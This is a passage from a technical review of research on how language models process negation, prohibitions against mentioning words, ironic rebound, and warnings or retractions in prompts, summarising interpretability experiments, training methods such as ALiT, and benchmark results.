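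### A shared signal and a favourite answer

Yoon and colleagues explain the failures differently. They asked four instruction-tuned models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", working mainly with Gemma 3-12B and running further tests on Gemma 3-4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1-8B. To find the mechanism, they first examined cases in which negation had succeeded and the model's answer had changed from, say, "Madrid" to "Paris".

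They swapped the attention flowing between groups of tokens and measured how much of that change in preference each swap accounted for. Information about "not" went first to the words that specify the kind of answer, such as "the capital of", with the largest effect in layers 8 to 11 (15%). From there it reached the final token around layers 22 to 25 (22%). Almost nothing passed directly from "not" to the end of the prompt (1%). Zhou and colleagues found a similar route, in which information about "not" reaches the end of the prompt through the phrase it negates.

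At the final token, "not" shifts the model's vector in much the same direction whatever the question. At layer 22 of Gemma 3-12B, the shifts had an average cosine similarity of 0.85 with their mean, where 1 would mean exactly the same direction. So the information arriving there isn't yet "Paris". It is closer to a general instruction to negate, which Yoon and colleagues call the negation signal. They tested it by taking the average shift $d$ and subtracting it from the model's vector $h$ on a negated question:

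$$h' = h - \beta d$$

With $\beta = 1$, this brought back the original answer in up to 49% of cases.

The signal was less clear in other models. At layer 24, the same subtraction raised the rate of original answers from 5% to 42% in Gemma 3-12B, but only from 1% to 12% in Qwen3.5-9B, and not at all in Llama. Layer 24 may be too late in Llama. In a follow-up on two sets of factual questions, subtracting the signal at layer 14 undid 21% of Llama's change in preference. Qwen's figure in that follow-up was only 5%.

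Once the signal arrives, three things happen in the later layers:

- Some attention heads retrieve less of the original answer. One of them, L31H13 (head 13 in layer 31), attends strongly to words like "Spain" in an ordinary question and much less after "not".
- Other heads attend more to words like "the capital of" and support the whole category of answers. In one question about a colour, such a head favoured "color", "colour" and "pigment".
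- Certain MLP neurons favour a particular alternative, such as "Paris".

The top 1% of neurons downstream of the signal, about 3,500 neurons, accounted for 40% of the total estimated effect in favour of the alternative. Resetting five heads to their values from the ordinary question undid 21% of the change in preference. Resetting 256 neurons undid 25%, and resetting both groups undid 35%. Resetting randomly chosen heads and neurons had effects of about 2% or less.

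The components' roles are less distinct than the list suggests. Restoring only what L31H13 draws from words like "Spain" undid less than 1% of the change, so this head is at most a small part of the mechanism. When the researchers doubled the neurons' response to "not", the log-probability of the original answer fell by 8.3 and that of the alternative fell by 1.1. The neurons that supposedly promote "Paris" therefore favoured it mostly by making "Madrid" less likely.

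Models often have a favourite answer to negated questions because, within a category, the neurons tend to favour the same candidates whatever the original answer was. Yoon and colleagues found the same pattern when they searched for the parts of the model's vector that control its answer. Negation left the part for the category mostly unchanged and moved the part for the particular answer towards that category's favourite. The model seems to lower "Madrid" and raise its favourite, "Paris", rather than identify Madrid as the city to exclude and then choose among the rest.

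### When the correction is too weak

The same changes occur when the model fails, but they are smaller. When the question contained "not", the share of L31H13's attention on words like "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6% in successful cases, and from 38.1% to 17.2% in cases where the model repeated its answer.

For 150 questions, the model succeeded with some wordings of the negation, such as "isn't", and failed with others, such as "never". Within this group, the head kept 16.2% of its attention on those words in the failures and 8.5% in the successes, so harder questions don't fully explain the difference.

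But the head's attention appears to be more a symptom of failure than its cause. Yoon and colleagues took 606 cases in which Gemma 3-12B repeated its answer and completely removed what five such heads, including L31H13, drew from the answer-related words. The model still gave the original answer 94.9% of the time. Doubling the neurons' response to "not" fixed many of the failures, though not most, lowering the rate to 58.6%. Doing both lowered it only slightly further, to 57.6%.

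Models repeat confident answers more often, but stronger retrieval does not explain why. Stronger retrieval could overcome the usual correction, so the researchers measured how much support the same attention paths gave the original answer in ordinary questions. That support was no greater for the questions that later failed in any of the four models, and in Gemma 3-4B it was lower.

### Training the model to correct itself more strongly

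Yoon and colleagues used their diagnosis to design a training method, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT). It takes the change that "not" already produces in the model's logits and exaggerates it until another answer wins. For an ordinary question $x$ and its negated version $x^{\text{neg}}$, a frozen copy of the model supplies the target logits:

$$\tilde{\ell}(\beta) = \ell(x) + \beta\,[\ell(x^{\text{neg}}) - \ell(x)], \qquad \beta \ge 1$$

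With $\beta = 1$, the target is the model's own output on the negated question. The method uses the smallest $\beta$ that puts some other token ahead of the original answer by $\alpha m$, where $m$ is the gap between the two highest logits on the ordinary question. A more confident answer therefore requires a larger correction. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 1 and capped $\beta$ at 20.

Suppose "Madrid" has a logit of 10 on the ordinary question and "Paris" is second with 6, so the margin is 4. Adding "not" changes the logits to 8 and 7, which narrows the margin but leaves "Madrid" ahead. Each unit of $\beta$ lowers "Madrid" by 2 and raises "Paris" by 1. At $\beta \approx 2.7$, the logits are about 4.7 and 8.7, and "Paris" leads by the required 4.

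The model then learns to match these targets:

$$\mathcal{L} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x^{\text{neg}}) \,\|\, \tilde{p}\big) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{orig}}$$

The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model's probabilities $p_\theta$ are from the target probabilities $\tilde{p}$, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{orig}}$ penalises changes to the model's answers on ordinary questions. The target comes from the model itself, so nobody has to supply a correct alternative.

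The researchers trained a LoRA adapter for Gemma 3-12B on about 15,000 pairs from PopQA, one of the six sources in their benchmark. They compared ALiT with three standard methods. Supervised finetuning trains the model to give a specified alternative. Unlikelihood training only lowers the probability of the original answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to prefer the alternative to the original.

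| Method | Answer changed, PopQA | Answer changed, other sources | Right kind of answer, other sources | Diversity, other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 58% | 47% | 97% | 80% |
| ALiT | 97% | 85% | 98% | 76% |
| Supervised finetuning | 97% | 87% | 99% | 39% |
| Unlikelihood training | 100% | 89% | 58% | 84% |
| DPO | 100% | 99% | 53% | 84% |

*Results for Gemma 3-12B from Yoon and colleagues. Diversity is the share of answers in a category other than the most common one.*

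All four methods taught the model not to repeat itself, but only ALiT avoided a serious side effect. After unlikelihood training or DPO, almost half of the changed answers to questions from the other sources were the wrong kind of thing. Supervised finetuning made the model rely on a few stock answers. On PopQA its diversity fell to 8%, meaning a single answer made up 92% of the responses in a typical category. ALiT barely affected accuracy on ordinary questions, and the average score on four general benchmarks fell from 78.0% to 77.7%.

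ALiT doesn't get rid of favourite answers. It raised the rate of changed answers only from 34% to 40% when the original answer was also the model's favourite, but from 53% to 67% for the other questions. Both final rates are well below the 85% and 97% in the table, so they must come from a different sample or weighting, which the paper doesn't explain. Yoon and colleagues also trained only one model.

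### Do different prompts explain the difference?

Both research groups find that information about "not" moves through other words to the end of the prompt, middle layers pass on the result, and later MLPs help to determine the answer. They disagree about what the model computes and why it fails. Zhou and colleagues argue that the model represents "not an amphibian" well enough, but a separate shortcut overrides it. Yoon and colleagues attribute the failure to the correction itself, which is unreliable because it consists of weakening one answer and promoting a favoured one.

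Differences between the prompts could explain much of the disagreement about what the model constructs. "Not a gas" leaves solids and liquids, a small group with familiar names, so the model has something definite to construct. "Not the capital of Spain" leaves every other city in the world, none with a special connection to the question, so a model asked for one might well default to a city it tends to produce anyway.

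However, some of the evidence for construction could also be explained by favourites. "America" is a sensible response to "not in Asia", but the model may produce it whenever a prompt excludes a continent. Testing whether "not in Europe" and "not in Africa" also produce "America" would help distinguish the two explanations.

Nguyen and colleagues found that when their six models translated sentences, they kept negated sentences negative and other sentences positive in at least 97% of translations from English and 93% of translations into English. One of these models, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1-8B, repeated its original answer to 71% of the negated questions in Yoon and colleagues' benchmark. Nguyen and colleagues also found a direction in each model that controls negation, by averaging the differences between pairs of sentences such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will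 not finish the chapter tonight". In Llama, adding this direction to the vectors of an English sentence made the translation negative in 95% of cases, and subtracting it from those of a negated sentence made the translation positive in 91%. Random directions of the same length never added a negation. A direction taken from one language usually worked in the others too.

This is independent evidence for a shared negation signal, including in Llama, where the late subtraction had failed. Translating a negated sentence requires carrying over the "not" without having to say what is true instead. The same model that struggles with negated questions does this almost perfectly, so its trouble probably starts when it has to find an alternative and rank it above an answer it has already learned.

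The two explanations for why models fail may partly describe the same thing. When L31H13 keeps attending to "Spain" after "not", one could call it either a retrieval head that negation has only partly suppressed or a shortcut head unaffected by negation. The attention sink ablation would disable the head in either case.

The effects differ in size, though. In Llama, ablating late attention raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, while removing what five selected heads drew from the answer-related words corrected only 3% of failures. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. The first disabled all attention in the later half of a base model and required only that "dog" outscore "frog". The second removed part of the output of five heads in an instruction-tuned model and required the model to write a different answer. The most direct way to find out would be to run each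 analysis on the other's type of question, which neither group did.

ALiT amplifies the total effect of "not" on the logits, so it should help whether the original answer wins because the correction is weak or because a shortcut works against it. Its success therefore doesn't settle which explanation is right.

### A smaller model, and an effect that changes direction

Experiments on GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model from 2019, give another reason to be careful about generalising from one set of prompts. Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, wrote 12,000 pairs of affirmative and negated sentences from eight templates. They scored each pair by how much "not" reduced the log-probability of a target word $t$, where $a$ is the affirmative opening and $n$ the negated one:

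$$\text{NES} = \log P(t \mid a) - \log P(t \mid n)$$

A positive score means that "not" made the target less likely, which is the right response when the target is "France" after "Paris is not the capital of". The average score on sentences about capitals was 2.04, so "not" typically cut the target's probability to about an eighth. Yet the paper counts every positive score as a failure and reports a 100% failure rate on these sentences, so its failure rates shouldn't be read as error rates.

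To find the responsible heads, the researchers replaced the output of individual heads on negated sentences with their output on the affirmative versions. The largest effects were in layers 4 to 6, especially in heads L5H11 and L4H4. Disabling the top heads raised the score on sentences about abilities, such as "can jump" and "cannot jump", for all five forms of negation tested, while disabling randomly chosen heads had little effect.

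On xNot360, a public set of 360 more natural sentence pairs, disabling the same heads slightly lowered the score, from 0.762 to 0.755. Putting back the heads' output from the affirmative sentences raised it to 0.764. Al Mofael and colleagues suggest that the heads mainly support affirmative statements in the artificial templates but respond to words like "not" in natural text. That is possible, but a drop of 0.007 changes the ratio between the two probabilities by less than 1%, too little to establish that the heads have a different role in natural text. The experiment does suggest that middle layers matter for negation in a small model as well as in larger ones, but it doesn't show whether these heads help or hinder GPT-2 in responding to "not".

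## Why telling a model not to mention something can make it mention it

A model that reads "the lighthouse at Port Ellery did not burn down" can write about the fire, provided it gets the facts right, so "There was no fire" is a good answer. If the prompt instead prohibits any mention of the fire, that answer fails, because the word must be absent from the whole reply. Even if a word had only a 0.1% chance of appearing at each of 500 positions, independently, it would appear in about 39% of replies.

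A prohibition also usually names what it forbids. The instruction "Do not say Madrid" puts "Madrid" in the prompt, where attention heads can copy it, while the question "What is not the capital of Spain?" doesn't contain the word.

Developers often use negative instructions. *Prompts in the Wild* (2026), an analysis of prompts in software code, reports that about 31% contain at least one, such as "don't make the answers too long". Many of these instructions concern style or length and don't forbid any particular word.

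### From pink elephants to current models

Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, told chatbots to avoid one topic and discuss a related one instead. For example, a chatbot for students applying to British universities might be told not to discuss American ones. The test conversations lead towards the forbidden topic, so models mentioned it about a third of the time even when they had not been told to avoid it.

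| Model | No prohibition | With prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-7B | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes-7B, after training | 34% | 17% |
| OpenHermes-13B | 34% | 34% |
| OpenHermes-13B, after training | 34% | 15% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

*How often each model mentioned the forbidden topic, from Castricato and colleagues.*

The rise for OpenHermes-7B is only three percentage points, with a reported uncertainty of 1.3 points either way, so it is safer to conclude that the prohibition didn't help than that it backfired.

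The training method Direct Principle Feedback starts with conversations in which the chatbot brings up the forbidden topic. A language model criticises the chatbot's last reply and rewrites it without the topic. DPO then trains the chatbot to prefer the rewritten reply to the original. Earlier methods had a model rank several replies, which the rewriting makes unnecessary. The test used pairs of topics that were not in the training data, so the trained models had learned to follow new prohibitions, not just to avoid certain topics.

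Current models follow simple prohibitions much better. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus, between 1 and 12 rules for a short piece of writing. The models obeyed a rule against using a particular word 98% of the time when it was the only rule, and 90% on average across all the rule counts. Compliance with this rule fell less as rules were added than compliance with almost any of the other 35 kinds. But it's easy to avoid a word that the text would rarely contain anyway, so these rates depend on which words the rules forbid.

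The party game Taboo is a harder test, because players have to describe a word without using the words most closely associated with it, which are the ones a model is most likely to use. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) gave two small open models 194 cards from the Italian version. Listing the forbidden words in the prompt helped both models avoid them. Gemma 3-4B succeeded on 34% of cards without the list and 91% with it. For gpt-oss-20b without reasoning, the list raised success from 25% to 72%, and with reasoning it reached 97%.

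### How likely the word was anyway

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured how the success of telling a model not to use a word depends on how likely the model is to use it otherwise. The study tested one open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 2,500 questions with a natural one-word answer, such as "beans" for "Spill the ___". The model answered each question with and without an instruction not to use that word.

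Rana defines semantic pressure, $P_0$, as the probability that the model gives the word when nothing forbids it:

$$P_0 = \sum_{v \in V} P(v \mid c)\, P(\text{end} \mid c, v)$$

Here $c$ is the prompt without the prohibition, and $V$ contains the word's variants, such as "paris" and "Paris". The second factor is the probability that the word ends there, so "Parisian" doesn't count as "Paris". $P_1$ is the same quantity with the prohibition in the prompt.

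Across 40,000 sampled answers, the model violated the prohibition 5% of the time when $P_0$ was below 0.2 and 44% of the time when it was 0.8 or more. Rana fitted this curve:

$$p(\text{violation}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{2.95 - 2.76 P_0}}$$

It rises from about 5% at $P_0 = 0$ to about 45% at $P_0 = 1$, although individual questions vary widely around it.

Prohibitions can still reduce the use of likely words. At pressures of 0.8 or more, the prohibition lowered the word's probability by about 0.56 on average, calculated from Rana's results for failures and successes. Below 0.2, it had almost no effect on average. It lowered the probability by an average of 0.02 in the 942 questions that the model got right, but raised it by an average of 0.41 in the 62 that the model got wrong. So a prohibition is most likely to backfire when the word was unlikely in the first place.

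To see how a prohibition can work and still fail, take two questions with the average probabilities from Rana's high-pressure cases. These are probabilities for the first token of the forbidden word. In the question that fails, the prohibition lowers the probability from 0.94 to 0.86. In the one that succeeds, it lowers it from 0.93 to 0.22. The log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, show how different these effects are:

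- In the failure, the log-odds fall from 2.75 to 1.82, a drop of about 0.9.
- In the success, they fall from 2.59 to −1.27, a drop of about 3.9.

A word is as likely as all the alternatives combined when its log-odds are zero. In the question where the prohibition failed, the word's log-odds had to fall by 2.75 to reach that point, and the prohibition lowered them by about a third of that amount.

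Rana sorts the failures by how the prohibition changed the word's probability.

| Effect of the prohibition on the word's probability | Failures (624) | Successes (1,876) |
|---|---|---|
| Raised it | 27.2% | 12.8% |
| Lowered it by more than 0.1 | 39.9% | 54.1% |
| Lowered it by 0.1 or less, or left it unchanged | 32.9% | 33.1% |

*Calculated from Rana. In a failure, the model's answer contains the forbidden word when it always picks the most likely next token.*

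In just over a quarter of failures, which Rana calls priming failures, naming the word made it more likely. In another 39.9%, the prohibition suppressed the word, but Rana argues that feed-forward networks (MLPs) in the late layers outweighed the suppression. For high-pressure questions, the last layer's MLP added an average of 12.4 to the word's logit in failures and 9.7 in successes, while attention subtracted 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. These averages cover all high-pressure failures, so they support Rana's explanation but don't show that it applies to every case in the 39.9%. In the remaining third, the prohibition had little effect.

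Rana tested whether priming happens because the model attends to "Paris" and overlooks "Do not". The model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes, so this pattern can't explain why some prohibitions fail.

The task itself may account for some of the violations. A model that has to name the capital of France in one word, without using "Paris", has no good answer, so it may answer correctly and break the prohibition. In ordinary writing, it could usually rephrase the sentence to avoid the word.

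### Ironic rebound

There is often other text between a prohibition and the point where the model might use the forbidden word. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) tested whether that text weakens the prohibition. When the model uses the forbidden word anyway, they call it "ironic rebound", a term from research on human thought suppression.

Their dataset, ReboundBench, has about 5,000 prompts, each with a topic, an instruction such as "Do not mention sheep", and up to 1,024 tokens of distractor text. Semantic distractors stay on the topic without using the forbidden word, as in "Cows and pigs are often raised for food". Syntactic distractors are grammatical filler with little content, and repetition restates the surrounding text. The researchers measured the probability that the forbidden word would come next in nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B.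 Their measure of rebound is

$$\Delta(\ell) = \log_2 p(X \mid \ell) - \mu_{\text{base}}$$

where $X$ is the forbidden word, $\ell$ is the length of the distractor on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\mu_{\text{base}}$ is the average of $\log_2 p(X)$ after the longest 5% of distractors. A rebound of 3 therefore means that the word is eight times as likely as it is after a very long distractor.

Semantic distractors produced the most rebound overall. Summed across all lengths and averaged over the nine models, rebound was 2.7 for semantic text, 2.2 for syntactic filler and 1.5 for repetition. The order varied by model. Bloom-560M, for instance, rebounded about as much with repetition as with semantic text, while GPT-OSS-20B showed almost no rebound with any distractor type.

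Mann and colleagues suggest that repetition helps because it strengthens suppression in the early layers, while on-topic text activates the parts of the model that amplify the word, but they didn't test this. A simpler explanation is that on-topic text makes other words on the topic more likely. After a sentence about cows and pigs, "sheep" is a natural word whether or not the prompt forbids it. Repetition makes the model more likely to keep repeating text that doesn't contain the word.

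The choice of baseline is a bigger problem. A recently used word is usually more likely to appear again than one from a thousand tokens earlier, so "Do mention sheep" might produce a similar curve. The measure shows that the forbidden word is more likely soon after the prohibition than long after it, but not that it is more likely than it would have been without any prohibition. The researchers created matching prompts without one, but they report their main results against the long-distractor baseline.

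The paper also describes rebound as growing with longer distractors, but its detailed results contradict this. In the eight models with substantial rebound, the effect fell to half its peak within the first quarter of the range of distractor lengths.

To find the source of the rebound, the researchers disabled each attention head in Llama-3-8B-Instruct in turn. Heads in layers 0 to 7 tended to suppress the forbidden word. The middle layers contained both the heads that suppressed it most, around layers 8 to 13, and the heads that amplified it most, around layers 12 to 17. About 15 to 20 of the model's more than 1,000 heads accounted for at least 80% of the rebound. The amplifying heads may respond to a word in the prompt regardless of the instruction around it, like the shortcut heads that favour "frog" after "not an amphibian". Disabling them on the prompt "Do mention sheep" would test that.

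### The comparison with human thought suppression

In the original experiments, the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked people not to think about a white bear and to signal whenever they did. According to the review *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts*, people who are suppressing a thought usually have it less often than a control group, unless they also have to do a demanding mental task. The rebound usually comes afterwards, when people may think about anything and those who suppressed the thought have it more often than the control group.

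Wegner attributed the return of suppressed thoughts to two processes. *No sound is more distracting than the one you're trying not to hear* describes them as an operating process, which looks for other things to think about, and a monitoring process, which checks for the unwanted thought and so keeps it active. When the operating process stops, the monitoring process makes the thought more likely to return.

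Following an instruction not to mention something is difficult for both models and people because it requires some representation of the forbidden thing. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) trained classifiers to detect 17 concepts in the internal vectors of Llama-3.1-8B. The classifiers detected a forbidden concept much better than one that the prompt didn't mention, even when the prompt only described the forbidden concept, for example as "a large white mammal living in arctic regions". The model's replies were also slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept. When told not to mention self-harm, models often wrote about crisis management and psychiatric care.

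But the concept was easiest to detect when the model was told to include it. In a full white-bear effect, it would be easier to detect when forbidden than when requested, and Ramnauth and Scassellati didn't find this overall. They also report that no replies mentioned a forbidden concept, compared with 10% when the concept wasn't in the prompt. That would be the opposite of rebound, but they excluded replies that broke the prohibition from their analyses of suppression, and it isn't clear whether they removed those replies before this count.

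Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, found the same order in Anthropic's Claude models. Lindsey asked them to write a given sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In most models, the word's internal representation was stronger than usual when they were told not to think about it, but weaker than when they were told to think about it. In newer models such as Claude Opus 4.1, the representation faded by the final layer, so it had essentially no effect on the output, while in the Claude 3 models it was still present in that layer. This may partly explain why newer models are better at keeping a word out of their replies.

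Otherwise, the models resemble people only in the outcome. Human rebound happens after the prohibition has ended, whereas these experiments test models while it is still in force. Mental load makes suppression harder for people, but Mann and colleagues measured the strongest rebound in models when there was little distractor text. A long distractor isn't obviously a mental load, since it also moves the forbidden word further back in the prompt. The experiments also don't identify a separate monitoring process in the models. Priming by a word in the prompt is enough to explain most of the results, and *Taming the white bear* lists repeated priming among the rival explanations of the human effect too.

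The effect in humans is disputed. *Reconsidering thought suppression and ironic processing* argues that the demanding tasks in these experiments made people switch between tasks, which alone could disrupt suppression. *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts* reports no rebound three months after people practised suppressing their fears.

### Is it better not to name the forbidden thing?

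Rana recommends wording that avoids the forbidden word, such as "Use only general geographic terms" instead of a ban on "Paris", but didn't test it. Such wording might prevent some of the 170 failures in which naming the word raised its probability. But in about 1,015 successes, naming the word lowered its probability by more than 0.1. An instruction that doesn't name the word would have to suppress it about as well in those cases, or the instruction would cause more failures than it prevents.

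The Taboo experiments, however, show that naming forbidden words can help a model avoid them. Gemma followed the rules on 91% of cards when the prompt named the words. When Candussio and colleagues left the words out and instead steered the model's internal vectors away from them, it followed the rules on only 56%. The steering was a crude intervention, though, and not a well-written positive instruction.

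Evidence on whether positive wording generally works better is mixed. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, asked models for answers of an exact length. Across eleven models, "Answer using exactly N words" worked 49.5% of the time, while "Avoid using any number of words other than N" worked 28.9% of the time. But "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" worked about as often as the positive version, at 50.1%. In a further test of nine models, a positive instruction with the number near the end of the sentence worked 36.7% of the time, close to the 33.8% for "avoid". The instruction's length and word order therefore matter as well as negation. None of these instructions bans a word, so the results apply only indirectly to prohibitions.

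Telling the model what to do instead has better support. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Do not think about pink elephant!*, asked an image generator to leave out an object. It succeeded 24% of the time with a simple "without" and 48% when the prompt also named a replacement. Both prompts named the forbidden object, so the improvement came from adding an alternative. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) reports a similar pattern when language models play a character whose attitude to risk affects unrelated answers. An instruction that stated where the attitude applied and what to do elsewhere limited this influence more often than a bare prohibition did. An alternative isn't always enough, though, as the untrained OpenHermes models were given one in their prompts and still mentioned the forbidden topic as often as before.

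If a model is likely to use an unwanted word, it makes sense to name the word in the instruction and say what to write instead. If the model is unlikely to use it, prohibiting the word has little benefit and may prime the model to use it, so it's often better to leave the prohibition out. This advice is an inference from separate experiments, none of which tests the same forbidden words in a current model with and without naming them in the instruction.

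If a word must never appear, software can block it by setting the logits of its tokens to minus infinity. Candussio and colleagues found that this raised Gemma's success at Taboo to between 96% and 98.5%. In most of the remaining failures, the model used the word it was supposed to describe, which neither the prompt nor the block had ruled out. Blocking can also remove harmless words that share a stem with a forbidden one, and it can't stop a model from expressing the same idea in other words.

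## Warnings in the prompt, and claims the model has already learned

A warning in the prompt may concern another passage in the same prompt or something the model learned in training. If the prompt contains both the report from Port Ellery and a notice that the report is false, attention heads can combine information from the two. If the model learned about the fire in training, the prompt contains only the notice. The claim is stored in the weights with everything else the model has learned, so the model has to identify which claim the notice refers to.

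### Warnings about a passage in the same prompt

Slocum and colleagues added disclaimers to documents that presented false claims as true, then asked models whether the documents were trustworthy. The models easily found the disclaimers and identified the documents as false, but finetuning models on the same documents still implanted most of the claims.

Models are worse at using such a judgment in another task. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) uses generated documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters, written in styles ranging from an encyclopedia to fan fiction and each labelled with a web address. In one task, a model received a single unreliable document, 15 irrelevant ones, and a question that only the unreliable document answered, such as the size of an agency's budget. The prompt told the model to ignore untrustworthy sources and to answer "I don't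 know" if it had nothing better. Although all the models could identify the better sources when asked directly, every one failed this task more than 35% of the time, and most repeated the unreliable document's answer almost every time.

The models did much better when a reliable document gave a different figure. This suggests they could distinguish the sources by quality but tended to use a bad source rather than give no answer. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 did better on every task. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. A web address is also a weaker signal than a notice that a passage is false.

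Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, tested more explicit warnings on small reasoning models. They added a hint to multiple-choice questions, such as "My dog thinks the answer is (C)", and sampled hundreds of answers per question to measure how far the hint moved the log-odds of the suggested answer. In one test, they put the hint inside an excerpt from a question-and-answer website. Above the excerpt, they described it as untrusted and told the model not to rely on its answer. Nearly all the suggested answers were wrong.

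| Model | Source of the hint | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | Professor | 3.60 | 2.06 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | Dog | 3.18 | 1.63 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | Professor | 3.67 | 1.71 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | Dog | 2.01 | 0.99 |

*Average increase in the log-odds of the suggested answer, from Guo and colleagues. The Gemma figures with the warning are calculated from the reported changes.*

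The warning removed about half of the hint's effect. If Qwen would choose a certain wrong answer 10% of the time without the hint, the shift of 3.67 from the hint alone would raise that to about 81%. With the warning, the shift of 1.71 would raise it to about 38%, which is still nearly four times the rate without the hint.

Guo and colleagues also attributed hints to a predictor that is right with probability $r$ and otherwise picks one of the three wrong answers at random. Such a predictor names C with probability $r$ if C is right, and with probability $(1-r)/3$ if another answer is right. By Bayes' rule, its prediction should therefore change the log-odds of C by

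$$\Delta = \ln\frac{3r}{1-r}$$

At $r = 25\%$ the predictor is no better than chance, so the hint should not change how often the model chooses the predicted answer. At $r = 0$ the predicted answer is certainly wrong, and the model should rule it out. But both models chose the predicted answer more often in both cases. Without a hint, each chose it about 49% of the time. When the prompt stated that the predictor was never right, Gemma chose it 73% of the time and Qwen 79%.

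The same models responded correctly to a negation. When the hint was that a professor thinks the answer is *not* C, the log-odds of C fell by an average of 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. A professor is more credible than an unnamed predictor, so the two hints differ in more than the form of denial. But the result is consistent with the difference between those forms, because the negation rules out C directly, while the statement about accuracy helps only if the model applies it to the prediction.

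At least some of the remaining effect comes from misunderstanding the task rather than misplaced trust. When the hint came from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", the average shift was still positive, at 0.44 in both models. In one written reasoning trace, Gemma treated the suggestion as an instruction to choose the malicious actor's answer. A clearer prompt might prevent this. Guo and colleagues tested only models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, so their figures may not apply to larger ones.

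Larger models can also be influenced by evidence that comes with a warning. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 invent evidence for false news claims and revise it until it was hard to refute. Other models then rated their belief in each claim from 1 to 5. For the subtlest claims, GPT-5's average rating rose from 1.94 without the evidence to 3.91 with it. The researchers then introduced the evidence with a warning about its deceptive intent. This lowered the rating to 2.81 when GPT-4.1 wrote the warning, but only to 3.51 when the open model Qwen2.5-72B wrote it. The warnings therefore undid between 20% and 56% of the rise.

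GPT-4.1 had also written the evidence, which may have given it an advantage in writing the warnings. The warnings described the purpose of the evidence but didn't state that the claim was false, so uncertainty about the claim could be a reasonable response from a model.

General advice to be sceptical seems to have less effect. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took reports of real clinical trials and replaced the treatment with made-up words, unrelated medicines, everyday objects such as bowling balls, or poisons such as mustard gas. They asked nine models whether an outcome was higher, lower or the same with the treatment, or uncertain. Even with a prompt that encouraged scepticism, no model answered "uncertain" as much as 13 percentage points more often, on average, than it did for the original reports. However, the questions were worded "given these studies",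 so a model could correctly report the result of a fictional trial without believing that bowling balls treat high blood pressure.

### When a retraction has too much effect

Models don't always give warnings too little weight. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, asked ten open models a question, withdrew one piece of evidence, and asked again. In their simplest task, the rule is to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. Candidate B has priority, so the right answer is B. The next message withdraws the statement that B has priority. The answer should then change unless B also has the highest score.

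| Task | Answer should stay | Answer should change | Should stay, with reasoning | Should change, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 46.7% | 93.1% | 74.5% | 91.8% |
| bAbI (tracking changes in a story) | 64.5% | 56.4% | 79.8% | 80.1% |
| FOLIO (logic) | 30.9% | 81.3% | 53.5% | 80.9% |
| ProofWriter (logic) | 28.6% | 42.3% | 41.2% | 58.4% |

*Accuracy after a retraction, averaged over ten models, from Park and colleagues.*

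In the candidate task, all the models had answered correctly before the retraction, but afterward they often dropped B along with the reason for choosing it. Their scores were closer to the opposite of what a model that ignored the retraction would get, which is 100% when the answer should stay and 0% when it should change. A short written explanation before the answer helped considerably. Asking five of the models to review the remaining evidence helped much less, raising accuracy on answers that should stay by an average of 3.2 percentage points across the four tasks.

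A model could make the same mistake with disclaimers. If someone withdraws the Port Ellery report but the parish records confirm the fire, a model that treats every retraction as a denial would wrongly conclude that there was no fire.

The wording and position of the warnings may explain why they had so much more effect here than in the experiments with hints. The retraction quoted the exact statement to disregard and came just before the question. The warning about the untrusted excerpt came before the excerpt and covered all of it. But the two experiments also used different models and tasks, so a direct test would have to change only the wording or position.

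### When the notice isn't in the prompt

A journal's retraction notice is a disclaimer that often appears separately from the paper. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models without internet access the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted papers and asked whether each had been retracted. In 82% to 88% of cases, the models wrongly answered that the paper had not been retracted. When they identified a retraction, they often gave the wrong reason.

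An earlier study, *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and Katsirea, 2025), had ChatGPT 4o-mini assess the quality of 217 retracted or otherwise doubtful studies 30 times each. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or a relevant error.

These results test what the models had already learned, so they don't show that the models ignored a warning in the prompt. Retractions are rare, so a model that knows nothing about a paper will usually be right if it guesses "not retracted". When Thelwall's models saw the title and abstract, they made only 28 false claims of retraction about 34,070 sound papers. A system that needs to avoid retracted work should therefore look up each paper's status and put it in the prompt.

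### Measuring how deeply a model holds a claim

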